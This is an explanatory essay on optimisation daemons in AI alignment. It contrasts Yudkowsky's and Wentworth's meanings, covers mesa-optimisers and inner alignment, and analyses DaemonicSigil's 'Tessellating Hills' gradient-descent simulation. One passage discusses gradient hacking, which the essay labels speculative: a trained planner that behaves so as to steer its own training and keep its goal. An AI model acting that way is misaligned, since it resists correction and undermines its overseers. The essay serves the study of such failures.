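# Optimisation daemons: how a secondary optimiser can emerge inside an imperfect search

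## What is an optimisation daemon?

An optimisation daemon is a pattern that arises inside an imperfect search process and steers the search in ways that preserve the pattern but make the search worse at its intended task. For example, some genes get into more than the usual half of an animal's offspring while making the animal less healthy. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, where researchers worry that something similar could happen during the training of a neural network. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) describes the general pattern and gives examples from chemistry, genetics and company management. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, had earlier used the word "daemon" for something different.

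### Search, and why it goes wrong

A search here is any process that goes through candidates and keeps some in preference to others. Suppose a baker wants a better bread recipe. The candidates are all the possible combinations of flour, water, salt, oven temperature and baking time, and together they make up the search space. The baker also needs an objective, which is a measure for comparing recipes, and chooses the number of loaves left on the shelf at closing time, where lower is better. Machine learning researchers call a quantity that training pushes down the "loss", so the number of unsold loaves is the baker's loss.

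The baker can't try every recipe, and most search spaces worth searching are far larger. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Someone who drew random arrangements of that many atoms, one per Planck interval (far less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second), would wait many times the age of the universe to get anything with wheels.

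So practical searches are mostly local. The baker starts from the present recipe, changes it a little, and keeps the change if fewer loaves are left over. Gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks, does the same thing more systematically. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values, called weights. Gradient descent estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights at once, a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

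In the bakery this might go as follows. One more notch of water would mean four fewer unsold loaves, and one more notch of salt would mean two more. With a step size of 0.1, the baker adds 0.4 of a notch of water, takes out 0.2 of a notch of salt, and can expect about two fewer unsold loaves (4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2). Then the baker measures both slopes again at the new recipe and takes another step. In symbols,

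$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of adjustable values after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes (the gradient) and $\eta$ is the step size. Researchers often picture all this as a loss landscape, a terrain with one point for every candidate and with the loss as its height. Gradient descent is then a walk downhill.

A search that only moves downhill may not reach the lowest point. This baker's customers might like a sourdough best, but the current recipe is a quick yeast loaf, and every recipe halfway between the two sells worse than either. A baker who compares only neighbouring recipes will therefore never reach the sourdough. The yeast loaf is a local minimum, meaning that it is better than every recipe near it but not the best overall.

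Both searches also depend on chance. The baker tries only the changes that happen to come to mind, and evolution works only on the mutations that happen to occur. Wentworth adds that in evolution a physical mechanism does the sampling, which will be important later. When an animal carries two variants of a gene, cell machinery determines which one goes into a given egg or sperm, and a gene can influence that machinery.

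The measure that guides a search can also be imperfect. The number of unsold loaves is only a rough measure of how good the bread is, since a rainy afternoon can leave many loaves unsold even when the recipe is excellent. Wentworth gives the example of a company that searches for profit. Its managers choose actions that look good on paper, or that make the managers themselves look good, and these don't always make money. Some of these actions also change how the company evaluates its actions. After such a change, looking good is an even worse guide to making money, which leaves more room for further changes of the same sort.

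An optimisation daemon is a pattern that affects how a search proceeds in a way that favours the pattern. The manager example contains a daemon. The yeast loaf example doesn't, because the mediocre recipe the baker is stuck on has no effect on how the baker looks for new ones.

### Yudkowsky's daemons: optimisers that optimisation produces

The older meaning of the word grew out of a question about why humans don't serve their genes faithfully. Wei Dai posed it on the last day of 2003 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Genes had built brains with desires that used to lead reliably to children. Dai argued that ideas now spread too fast for genes to keep up, and that technology such as birth control lets people satisfy the old desires without having children. Dai feared that a superintelligent AI would get round its built-in desires just as easily. The message did not use the word "daemon",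 and it had little effect. Dai reprinted it years later in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, and guessed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had reinvented the idea around 2016.

LessWrong Wiki's *Mesa-Optimization* also gives that as the probable date of *Optimization daemons*, the article that gave the idea its name. Yudkowsky wrote it for Arbital, a site of explanatory articles. He claimed that heavy optimisation of a system can turn the system into an optimiser. For example, natural selection optimised DNA until some of it specified brains that could make their own plans. Selection favoured such brains because their goals at first served reproduction. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, and the link between their goals and the copying of their DNA weakened.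 In Yudkowsky's terms, humans are daemons of natural selection. The fear for AI was that a powerful system might optimise one of its own components so heavily that the component became an optimiser too, with a goal nobody had chosen.

Yudkowsky listed four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever such pressure exists. The first is that the pressure is too weak to produce an optimiser. The second is that the space of candidates is too restricted to contain one, which Yudkowsky thought was probably true of three-layer networks with no feedback connections and fewer than a trillion neurons. If neither holds, the AI must either understand the problem well enough to avoid creating other reasoners, or create only ones that share all its goals and safety properties. None of these conditions concerns flaws in the search, and a better search would, if anything, be more dangerous.

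Other researchers took up the word in this sense. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* lists two posts that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017, including one on whether daemons are a problem even for ideal agents. Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) describes a daemon as a reasoner with its own aims that predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive, and that might stop predicting well under other conditions. Christiano was fairly convinced that such daemons afflict Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible program, which would mean that even an exhaustive search can have them. He attributed the problem to "too much compute".

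In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out to replace the word "daemon", and it soon fell largely out of use in this sense. They found it potentially misleading because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made people think of a little person inside the machine. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search, although the person who designed it was one. Most neural networks don't search either. When training produces a network that does, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from "mesa", which they give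 as the Greek for "below".

The objective inside a mesa-optimiser need not match the one used in training. Programmers write the training objective, while the network's internal objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well. Making the two match is what Hubinger and colleagues call inner alignment. They distinguish it from outer alignment, which is making the training objective match what the programmers want.

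### Wentworth's daemons: patterns that exploit a flawed search

Eight months after that paper, Wentworth gave the discarded word a new use, spelling it "demon". The essay opens with a fable about a ball rolling down a landscape whose bumps grow into walls that steer it. Wentworth claims that some searches are imperfect, that some patterns exploit the imperfection, and that in a rich enough search space a feedback loop can make them increasingly good at exploiting it. In *Tessellating Hills*, a follow-up from the same month, DaemonicSigil wrote that a daemon keeps itself going by taking advantage of "the imperfect nature of the search function".

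A commenter asked Wentworth whether such patterns have to be clever, since the ball's adversaries in the fable sound cunning. Wentworth replied, "I'm agnostic on demonic intelligence", and pointed instead to the process that produces daemons. The original search, or outer search, sets off a selection among patterns, in which those that are good at steering the search persist and the others drop out. Wentworth calls this selection a secondary optimiser, and the patterns that survive it are daemons. On this account, the idea is alarming because patterns survive by keeping better candidates out of the outer search's reach, so the secondary optimiser consistently works against that search.

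Another commenter objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not an optimiser, and that any account of daemons must therefore have them making deliberate choices. The first claim is right by the strict definition in Hubinger and colleagues, since a wall in a landscape doesn't search through anything or represent an objective. "Secondary optimiser" is a loose name for a selection process, as when people call evolution an optimiser. But daemons don't have to make deliberate choices, because selection can favour walls that steer well without any wall choosing anything.

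The two meanings are related. Wentworth thought that Hubinger and colleagues had already described the relation between a secondary optimiser and its daemons fairly well, including when the daemons would be more or less intelligent than the process that produces them. If the secondary selection ran for long enough, it might produce daemons that plan, as the evolution of life eventually did. But the loop can start without planning, which would emerge only late in the process.

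### A planner and a gene

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained on mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, where every door in the training mazes is red. If the resulting agent is a planner that compares possible routes and picks one ending at something red, it is a mesa-optimiser, and a daemon in Yudkowsky's sense. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would walk competently to the furniture. Gradient descent kept it because it reached doors, which is what the reward measured, and it influenced the search only through its score. It survived because the training mazes never separated doors from redness, but it did nothing to create or widen that gap, so it is not a daemon in Wentworth's sense.

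Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, describes the t haplotype in *Genes did misalignment first* (2025). It is a block of genes that mice inherit as a unit, and in males it in effect poisons the sperm that lack it. Sperm that carry the block swim badly, but most of their rivals are dead, so the block spreads even though it makes its hosts less fit. It is not a mesa-optimiser, because no part of it represents a goal or compares plans. It is still a daemon in Wentworth's sense, because it biases evolution's sampling step towards itself.

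A single system could be both. Elmore considers a trained planner that realises training may change its goal and behaves in whatever way will steer the changes. Researchers call this gradient hacking. Elmore also describes a more mindless possibility, in which some circuits in a network resist change: "They survive because they survive". Elmore labels both possibilities as speculation, and only the mindless one resembles the mouse gene.

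By then few people distinguished the two meanings. In April 2021 a reader of LessWrong, the forum where much of this literature appeared, had asked in *Old post writing on optimization daemons* for help finding an essay about a daemon that forces a model along narrow paths between high walls. The reader believed Yudkowsky had written it, but it was Wentworth's. Four years later a commenter called niplav, replying to Elmore, matched the scheming planner to the mesa-optimiser and the stubborn circuits to "optimization daemons", a "now-forgotten concept". niplav also noted that a mesa-optimiser is a whole network that runs a search, whereas one network could hold several stubborn circuits at once.

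New LessWrong posts were still linking to Wentworth's essay in the summer of 2026, but the mesa-optimiser has had far more attention, and readers can easily mistake Wentworth's daemon for an old name for the same thing. From here on, "daemon" has only Wentworth's meaning: a pattern, clever or not, that steers an imperfect search in a way that preserves or strengthens the pattern. A trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal is a mesa-optimiser, whether or not it steers its own training.

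## How does a chance bump become a wall that steers the search?

Wentworth explains how daemons form by comparing gradient descent on a loss landscape to a ball rolling down a hill. The hill has as many horizontal directions as the search has adjustable values, so the ball can move sideways in far more directions than on a real hillside. Small random jolts also knock the ball about. Neural network training has similar jolts because engineers usually estimate the slope from a small sample of the data, so each estimate is slightly off.

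### The ball and the bumps

*Demons in Imperfect Search* starts with a ball rolling downhill past a steep drop, with only a small bump between the ball and the drop. A jolt would knock it over the bump sooner or later. But the bump gets taller as the ball rolls along, and soon no likely jolt is big enough. The path narrows, twists and flattens out, until the ball is creeping down a nearly level channel between high walls. It is still going downhill, but it will practically never reach the much lower places on the other side of the wall.

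Wentworth then explains how the ball got into the channel. The many bumps it had met earlier lay beside its path by chance and had little effect. Every so often, though, two bumps close together pushed it in different directions. If one pushed left and the other right, and the left-pushing bump was a little steeper, the ball went left. It was then out of range of the right-pushing bump, while the other bump went on steering it. The same thing happened at the next such place. After many repetitions, the ball was rolling beside bumps that were tall and that kept it away from other bumps, because it had already left behind the bumps without those qualities.

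### Nothing builds the walls

The story doesn't explain what makes the bumps grow. A commenter, Raemon, asked why they should be weak at first and stronger further on. Wentworth revised the passage but admitted to having no good mathematical description of how daemons arise. In 2025 a reader of *Demons, Simulators and Gremlins*, a post that applies the idea to language models, was still asking for one.

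In ordinary gradient descent, the height of every point in the landscape is fixed before the ball starts to roll, as long as the training data and the loss stay the same. The walls seem to grow only because the ball rolls into a part of the landscape where they were already high.

That still doesn't explain why the ball should go where the walls are high. A ridge that gets taller towards the east gets lower towards the west, and a ball that wandered at random would be as likely to go one way as the other. What makes the difference is the ridge's own push. Suppose that the ridge tips the ball east, and that it does so more strongly the taller it is. Let $x_t$ be the ball's distance, after $t$ steps, to the east of the line where the ridge begins. If each step adds a tenth of the distance so far, then

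$$x_{t+1} = (1 + k)\,x_t, \qquad k = 0.1$$

A ball that starts 1 centimetre east of the line is more than a metre east of it after 50 steps, and well over 100 metres after 100, because each push moves the ball to where the next push is stronger. If the ridge tips the ball west instead, so that $k = -0.1$, then after 50 steps the ball is about a twentieth of a millimetre from the line, where the ridge has almost no effect on it.

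The two ridges were equally strong where the ball started. The first took over because it happens to push the ball in the direction in which the ridge grows, and this match alone creates the self-reinforcing loop. Gradient descent doesn't prevent this, because the side of the ridge slopes down to the east, so each step east lowers the loss. The calculation is only an illustration, and no real ridge would follow such a rule indefinitely, but DaemonicSigil deliberately built a landscape with this kind of match, and a simulated ball got stuck on it.

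A commenter called romeostevensit noticed that the story is also missing a way for the daemon to draw energy from the search, which one might expect it to need to keep its walls up. The walls take nothing from the ball because, on a fixed landscape, they require no upkeep.

In Wentworth's chemical example, systems tend towards states with less free energy, roughly the energy available to do work. To get from one state to another they often have to cross a barrier, as the ball has to get over a bump. Some molecules raise or lower these barriers. Wentworth suggests that early in the Earth's history a few molecules happened to change the barriers in a way that produced more of the same molecules, and that life grew out of this loop.

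Here the barriers seem to change during the search. If we treat the quantity of each molecule as another dimension of the landscape, however, the landscape stays fixed, and the system moves to a region with different barriers as the molecules multiply. So whether a daemon reshapes the landscape or draws the search into another part of it often depends on how we describe the system.

### The same pattern in a company

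Wentworth finds four parts in the story: a search, a flaw in it, something that exploits the flaw, and a loop that makes the exploitation more and more effective. The examples of chemicals and company managers have the same four parts.

| | Ball | Early chemistry | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Gradient descent lowers the loss | Small random changes lower free energy | People try things and keep what makes money |
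| Flaw | The search registers only the slope nearby | The system reaches only states close to its present one | Managers choose what sounds appealing to them |
| Exploitation | Walls cut off the steep drop | Molecules alter the barriers between states | Managers choose actions that make them look good |
| Loop | The ball drifts towards walls that steer it better | Altered barriers lead to more of the same molecules | Some of these actions change how the company judges actions |

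Suppose the loop runs in a software firm that wants profit but can't know in advance which projects will be profitable, so a committee of managers picks the ones with the best proposals. One manager, whose team is good at attracting users, persuades the committee to judge projects by how many people sign up. Projects that give the product away now do very well. The firm promotes the people who ran them, and some join the committee, where they favour another measure that suits their own projects. The firm can end up losing money without anyone wanting it to, because each change of measure only has to help the people who benefited from the previous one.

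This story is plausible, but Wentworth gives no evidence for it, such as a named company, figures or a study. Managers may well sometimes choose what makes them look good. The last step, in which the changes build on one another faster than anyone corrects them, is more doubtful. A firm that stops making money eventually closes, and its owners may replace the managers long before that. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes competition between firms as a slow check of this kind on the planning inside them. Branwen also observes that technology companies are internally very unlike a competitive market, so a bad measure might last for years before the check takes effect.

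The example is also weak because managers can plan, so ordinary self-interest would explain much of their behaviour even if no selection among patterns took place. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on the essay that the managers were its only real-world case with clever daemons. The example is therefore weak evidence on whether a mindless process could do the same. Another commenter later suggested democratic politics and drug addiction as further examples. Politicians have reason to preserve the voting system that elected them, and some of what addicts do to get a drug, such as stealing, takes them further from the relief they wanted from it. Wentworth liked both suggestions, but they too are only sketches.

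### How is this different from a local minimum?

Kokotajlo also asked how a daemon differs from an ordinary local minimum, like the yeast loaf that the baker can't improve by small changes. Wentworth replied that the difference is the secondary optimiser. Kokotajlo objected that one could say any pit has a secondary optimiser whose objective is that pit, and asked how twisting walls differ from a simple crater.

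Wentworth answered that the important difference is whether selection actually took place, not the shapes themselves. Kokotajlo's restatement of this point is probably the clearest in the discussion. A ball that is vulnerable to local minima stops in the first pit that is big enough, whereas in the daemon story the walls compete, and the ball ends up with one that steers better than those it left behind.

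Kokotajlo used this test to downgrade one of his own examples. EURISKO, a program that invented its own rules of thumb, once produced a rule that took credit for other rules and so was used more often. Kokotajlo thought that probably no other rule would ever have displaced it, which would make it only a local minimum.

That seems too strict. The rule changed how the program searched in a way that favoured the rule, which the yeast loaf never does. It is better to separate whether something is a daemon from whether there is a secondary optimiser. A single ridge that draws the ball to where the ridge is taller is already a daemon, even without rivals. If it has rivals, there is also a secondary optimiser, and the daemons can get better at steering as the search goes on. The danger Wentworth describes depends mostly on this improvement.

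A reader of the Alignment Newsletter, a summary of alignment research, thought that machine learning researchers had already studied the same thing. Small differences in a search's starting point can lead it to very different local minima. Searches from a wide range of starting points end up in the minima with large basins, so one could say that the search selects for those minima. But this selection happens only once in each run, and a basin doesn't get wider because a ball has rolled into it. In Wentworth's story, each contest affects which walls the ball meets next, so the effects can add up over a run.

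A researcher therefore can't identify a daemon from the final state of a search alone. A ball behind a high wall might have arrived there through a long series of contests or dropped in right away. To tell which, the researcher would need a record of the ball's route, and preferably the routes of many balls released from different places.

### When does a feedback loop amount to selection?

Because a daemon doesn't have to be an optimiser, Asya Bergal concluded in the Alignment Newsletter of March 2020 that one might appear even during training on a narrow task, where a network would gain nothing by searching for solutions itself. A daemon needs only a self-reinforcing flaw in the search. The worry about mesa-optimisers is greatest when training covers varied tasks, because a network that can search for solutions may then score best.

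Richard Ngo's comment that a self-reinforcing loop is not an optimiser does raise a harder question about the secondary optimiser, which is whether several loops in one system are enough to produce selection. Wentworth thought so, and argued for it in March 2020 with an example from chemistry. Suppose that a pool contains two kinds of molecule, X and Y, and that each speeds up the reaction that produces it. If X doubles every two hours and Y every hour, then after ten hours one molecule of X has become 32 and one of Y has become 1,024. In general, close to a steady state, small changes $\delta$ in the quantities of the molecules follow

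$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = J\delta$$

where $J$ is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each quantity on the growth of every other. Each positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$ (a growth rate of the system as a whole) corresponds to a loop with a doubling time of $\ln 2/\lambda$. These equations contain no term for fitness, and yet Y seems to be winning because it is fitter. Wentworth suspected that one could redescribe any system with several such loops as a competition, and wanted a method for working out what the competition selects for.

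A reader replied that the equation itself is a counterexample, because it can have many positive eigenvalues that simply describe several quantities growing independently. In the example, Y grows faster than X, but there are 32 molecules of X after ten hours whether or not the pool contains any Y.

Another reader added the missing condition that progress along one loop must hold back the others. *Design principles, growth laws, and competition of minimal autocatalysts* (2024), a theoretical study of molecules that speed up their own formation, notes that the faster ones hold back the others when all of them form from a common molecule. But it also presents simple designs that grow more slowly than exponentially yet have an advantage over exponential growers when they compete for a shared resource. Someone in the discussion with Wentworth had imagined a case in which X can take Y apart and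 use the pieces, so that Y would pull ahead at first and later disappear.

In the ball story, the shared resource is the ball, which can be in only one place, but the bumps compete for it only if they push in incompatible directions. If one ridge pushes east and another west, the ball can follow only one of them, whereas if one pushes east and the other north, the ball may go north-east and both ridges may get stronger. Wentworth allowed for this when he told Kokotajlo that the ball would end up beside at most one bump provided that the bumps ran in different directions, but the example of east and north shows that this condition is too weak.

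Even real competition may not be enough. A pencil balanced on its point can fall in any direction, each direction reinforces itself, and falling one way rules out all the others. But the pencil falls whichever way it is first nudged, and then it lies there. When someone raised this example, the reader who had proposed the condition conceded that the condition was too hasty, and suggested adding a requirement that the result not depend much on the starting conditions.

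Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses a similar test to define optimisation, counting a system as optimising if it still reaches its target after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl also passes, so the test can't distinguish daemons from local minima, but it does help distinguish selection from luck. Suppose a researcher releases a hundred balls from different places. If nearly all of them end up beside unusually strong walls, after leaving weaker ones behind, something is selecting for strong walls. If each ball ends up beside whichever ridge it met first, the landscape contains loops but no secondary optimiser.

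### Why would the winners work against the search?

According to Wentworth, the secondary optimiser consistently opposes the outer search, and the two are in effect playing a game in which one hides information from the other. In the chemical example, the secondary optimiser is biological evolution. The outer search lowers free energy, while evolution often favours organisms that store it and use it later for the reactions they need. For example, a seed full of starch is far from its state of lowest free energy, and burning it would bring it much closer.

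Bergal's summary in the Alignment Newsletter more cautiously describes daemons as pushing the search in a direction "orthogonal" to its objective, or at right angles to it. This describes a single push better. A ridge that tips the ball east doesn't send it back uphill, and if there were nothing of interest to the west, the detour would do very little harm.

Ridges end up opposing the search because those that let the ball through stop steering it. If two ridges stand between the ball and the steep drop, and only the first has a gap, the ball will eventually fall through the gap and the first ridge will stop steering it. The second ridge will keep the ball away from the drop, although nothing about it is aimed at the drop. Similarly, a channel that lets the ball down quickly soon loses its influence, because the ball stops rolling once it reaches the bottom of the landscape. A nearly level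 channel can hold the ball for a very long time, so late in the search the ball is likely to be in a slow channel.

Wentworth is right that selection among walls can produce opposition without any hostile intent, but "consistently" is too strong. Some patterns spread by helping the outer search. Enzymes, the molecules that control most reactions in living cells, generally lower barriers, so they make free energy fall faster along the routes they open. A manager can also look good by making the company a lot of money. A pattern becomes an obstacle when the outer search could do better by leaving it, and the patterns that remain by then tend to be hard to leave.

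### Can a program be trapped or robbed?

A commenter called yongqli doubted that any of this applies to software. A physical system can't go back in time, but a program can return to a saved copy of itself, start again from a random point, or run many searches at once, so it can always leave a dead end, even if it wastes effort there first. Yongqli also argued that an attacker in the physical world can steal resources and use them to attack again, whereas a misleading pattern in a data set gains no resources from the time a program wastes on it.

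No one answered yongqli directly. The closest reply was Wentworth's to Shmi, a commenter who had asked whether simulated annealing already solves the problem. Simulated annealing accepts some uphill steps, often at first and then more and more rarely, so that the search can climb out of shallow pits. Wentworth expected daemons in any imperfect search, though their form would depend on what the search can detect and what it would take to hide something from it. Wentworth's only argument for this prediction was that annealing was inspired by physical systems much like the one in the chemical example.

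yongqli is right in principle that the ball need not stay trapped, since a copy saved before it entered the channel could take a different route. But somebody has to decide to use the copy, and a ball creeping along a channel looks much like one that has nearly reached the bottom of the landscape, because in both cases the loss has almost stopped falling. The copy also has to be old enough, because if the ball was already beside a ridge that draws it further in when the copy was saved, it may well go the same way again.

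The point about theft holds for a fixed landscape, where a wall gains nothing from the ball it holds back. It doesn't hold for the company, where managers who win one round get budgets and staff that help them win the next, or for molecules that use up their rivals' raw material. Some programs are more like the company. If a program gives more computing time to rules that have done well, a rule that falsifies its record takes time from the others and can use it to falsify more.

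## What does the simplest computer model of a daemon show?

On 20 February 2020, DaemonicSigil published *Tessellating Hills*, a model that replaces the rolling-ball story in *Demons in Imperfect Search* with a formula. The model runs gradient descent on a landscape simple enough for a reader to work out what every part does, and the search gets stuck after a few thousand steps.

### The landscape

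The ball's position is a list of 17 numbers, $x_0$ to $x_{16}$. With $n = 16$, its loss is

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -x_0 + \epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j \cdot \text{splotch}_j(\mathbf{x})$$

The term $-x_0$ stands for what the search is meant to do. It gives the ball a main pull with a constant slope of 1, so each unit the ball gains along $x_0$ lowers the loss by one unit. The loss can keep falling forever.

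The rest of the formula adds ripples. The program makes each "splotch", a pattern of hills and hollows, by adding five sine waves with random heights and directions. Each pattern repeats after $2\pi$ units (about 6.3) along any of the 17 coordinates.

The other 16 numbers, $x_1$ to $x_{16}$, are side coordinates, and each sets the strength of one pattern. For example, pattern 7 is absent when $x_7$ is 0, and its hills are twice as high when $x_7$ is 10 as when $x_7$ is 5. When $x_7$ is −10, the pattern is as strong as at 10 but upside down, with hollows in place of hills.

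These changes are gradual because $\epsilon$ is only 0.0025. If the ball moves one repeat along $x_7$, the weight of pattern 7 changes by only about 0.016, so the hills there look almost the same as before. After ten repeats the change is 0.16, and over a long journey the mixture of patterns can become quite different.

If all the side coordinates stayed at zero, there would be no ripples, and the ball could roll down the full slope indefinitely. A ball that gets stuck elsewhere has therefore missed a much better route.

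### How a pattern strengthens itself

Along $x_0$ and along any side coordinate $x_i$, the slopes that gradient descent follows are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0} = -1 + \epsilon \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial\, \text{splotch}_j}{\partial x_0}$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \epsilon\, \text{splotch}_i + \epsilon \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial\, \text{splotch}_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope along $x_0$ changes because each pattern in the sum after the −1 varies along $x_0$ as well as along the side coordinates, so the ripples sometimes add to the main pull and sometimes oppose it. This answers a commenter who couldn't see why the slope would ever change, since $-x_0$ alone is a straight ramp.

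Along a side coordinate, the term $\epsilon\,\text{splotch}_i$ is the effect of making pattern $i$ stronger. If the ball is in one of that pattern's hollows, strengthening the pattern deepens the hollow and lowers the loss, so gradient descent strengthens it. This effect is tiny, typically about 0.006 against a main pull of 1. The sum after this term is the sideways push of the ripples, which grows as the patterns get stronger.

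It might seem that these pushes would cancel, because a ripple that pushes the ball left on one face pushes it right on the other. A simpler landscape, with one side coordinate $y$ and a single wave, shows why they don't:

$$L = -x_0 + \epsilon\, y \cos(x_0 - y)$$

The crests here run diagonally across the ball's path. The uphill face of each ripple opposes the main pull and pushes the ball towards larger $y$, while the downhill face pushes it back towards smaller $y$. The ball takes longer to cross the uphill face, so the net push is towards larger $y$.

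While the ripples are weak, the difference comes to a sideways drift of about $(\epsilon y)^2$ for each unit the ball moves forward. For every 100 units forward, the ball drifts 1 unit sideways if $\epsilon y$ is 0.1 and 4 units if it is 0.2. The drift increases $y$, which makes the ripples higher, and higher ripples make the drift faster. When $\epsilon y$ reaches 0.5, the ball can no longer climb out of the hollow between two crests. It then follows the hollow, moving as far sideways as forward.

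This is the self-reinforcing loop. It starts very slowly and then speeds up abruptly because the drift depends on the square of the ripples' height.

A single diagonal wave can steer the ball but can't stop it, because the hollow keeps going downhill forever. The ball stops only where hollows running in different directions cross and form a pit. At the bottom of a pit, the ripples slope uphill along $x_0$ with a gradient of exactly 1, which cancels the main pull, and the sideways slopes are zero. There are sixteen patterns with five waves each, so many crossings are possible.

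### What happened in the run

In DaemonicSigil's run, all 17 coordinates started at zero, and the program took 5,000 steps. At each step it moved the ball 0.2 units in the steepest downhill direction and added a random jolt of about the same length. The downhill move had a fixed length, whereas the steps in standard gradient descent get shorter as the ground flattens.

For about the first 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered more or less at random. At 0.2 units a step, the ball would have travelled about 500 units in that time, or roughly 80 repeats of the ripples. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew drastically, though its growth slowed after step 3,500. From about step 4,000, the ball was stuck in a local valley. DaemonicSigil thought it would probably stay there indefinitely.

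The jolts also move the side coordinates, but a rough estimate from the settings, which is not part of the original post, suggests that the jolts alone could not have made the ripples strong enough to trap the ball. They move each side coordinate by about $0.2/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.05$ per step. Because random movements partly cancel, the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 2,500 steps, a typical side coordinate would be about $(0.2/\sqrt{17}) \times \sqrt{2500} \approx 2.4$ units from zero.

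A pattern of strength 1 has a typical slope along $x_0$ of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, given how the program picks its waves. Sixteen unrelated patterns together are typically $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times as steep as one. The typical slope of all the ripples after 2,500 steps is therefore

$$0.0025 \times 2.4 \times 3.2 \times 4 \approx 0.08$$

or about 8% of the main pull. To match the main pull, the side coordinates would have to be 13 times as far from zero. Noise alone would need about $13^2$, or 170, times as long to take them there, which is more than 400,000 steps. The ball was stuck after 4,000. A pit can form where the ripples are steeper than usual, so the true figure for noise alone may be several times lower, but it would still be far above 4,000. The ripples themselves must have done most of the pushing.

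The fixed step length may have contributed to the slowdown. The commenter who asked about the slope along $x_0$ pointed out that, when every step is equally long, steep sideways slopes take up most of each step. For example, if the combined sideways slope is three times the slope along $x_0$, the ball gains only about 0.06 units along $x_0$ per step, instead of 0.2. The ball can therefore almost stop moving along $x_0$ while there is still a slope in that direction. The same commenter thought that the ball might be circling the centre of a well in the last phase. The reply was that the enlarged graphs showed only wobbles from the noise, with no regular oscillation. A run with ordinary steps would show how much of the slowdown came from the step rule, but nobody in the discussion reported one.

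### Does the best pattern win, or the first?

DaemonicSigil described the result as selection among patterns. A commenter elaborated that several patterns may reinforce themselves, but the one that pushes hardest beats the rest. The run shows that some combination of patterns won, but not that it won because it pushed hardest.

Another commenter reran the model with only one side coordinate, to draw the whole landscape as a surface. The ball got stuck again. This worried DaemonicSigil, because a single pattern has no competition, so the model might not depend on selection at all. DaemonicSigil then tried a few other seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. Each new seed changed both the waves and the jolts. With some seeds, such as 1725, no daemon appeared, and DaemonicSigil concluded that selection probably did matter.

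The commenter disagreed. With seed 1725, the ridges happened to run exactly at right angles to $x_0$, so they couldn't deflect the ball. In a longer run, even this ball slowed dramatically after about 15,000 steps. The commenter's simpler explanation was that the ball gets caught on the first slanted ridge it meets, without any serious selection.

The objection holds for the one-dimensional version, where a single pattern has no others to compete with. The explanation for seed 1725 is less convincing. The ridges run exactly straight across only if none of the five waves has a sideways component, which happens for only one seed in 3,125 under the program's settings. But DaemonicSigil had tried only a few seeds and found more than one without a daemon.

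A more serious weakness of the rerun is that the ball could have got stuck without any loop, because the jolts carried it to where the ripples were high. To get the effect with one side coordinate, the commenter raised $\epsilon$ from 0.0025 to 0.10, so the ripples grow 40 times as fast as they did with the original value when the ball moves sideways. By the same rough estimate as before, noise alone would then make the ripples as steep as the main pull after about 500 steps.

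In the original version, with 16 patterns, both explanations are probably partly right. The drift grows with the square of a pattern's strength, so a small early lead matters a lot. Suppose pattern 3 steers the ball twice as well as pattern 9, but the jolts have already carried $x_9$ twice as far from zero as $x_3$. If each grew on its own, the two would take over at about the same time. The pattern that takes over is therefore likely to be one that steers fairly well and got an early lead by luck.

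The patterns compete with one another, which is a condition for selection. Each step has a total length of 0.2 units, so a pattern that pushes the ball hard along one coordinate leaves less movement along the others. With ordinary steps, whose length isn't fixed, the patterns would compete only where they pushed the ball in incompatible directions.

The model is small enough that a researcher could release many balls on the same landscape, changing only the jolts, and see whether the same patterns nearly always win. Changing the seed in the published code can't show this, because one seed sets both the landscape and the jolts.

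### A thousand dimensions

Another reader asked what would happen with 10,000 dimensions, and how the number of dimensions affects the time before the ball gets stuck. It is harder to get stuck when there are many dimensions, because a point is a local minimum only if the ground rises in every direction, and each extra dimension is another possible way out. This matters for AI because even a small neural network has far more than 16 adjustable values.

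About two and a half years after the original post, Ulisse Mini ran the program with 1,000 side coordinates for 10,000 steps. Mini thought the ball appeared to be "on the way to" a minimum, but wasn't sure whether the other settings should have changed as well.

Others drew different conclusions from this single run. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, describes the results as very different from the original ones. Pope thought they "weakly suggested" that more dimensions make daemons less likely. Pope uses the episode to illustrate how rarely an experiment in alignment research settles an argument. In a separate discussion, a commenter went further, writing that in the more realistic case the daemon "went away, or was going away".

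The commenter's version is the hardest to defend, because Mini reported only that the ball seemed to be getting stuck more slowly, not that it had escaped. Pope interprets the result more carefully but assumes that the number of dimensions was the only important change, and the formula shows that it wasn't.

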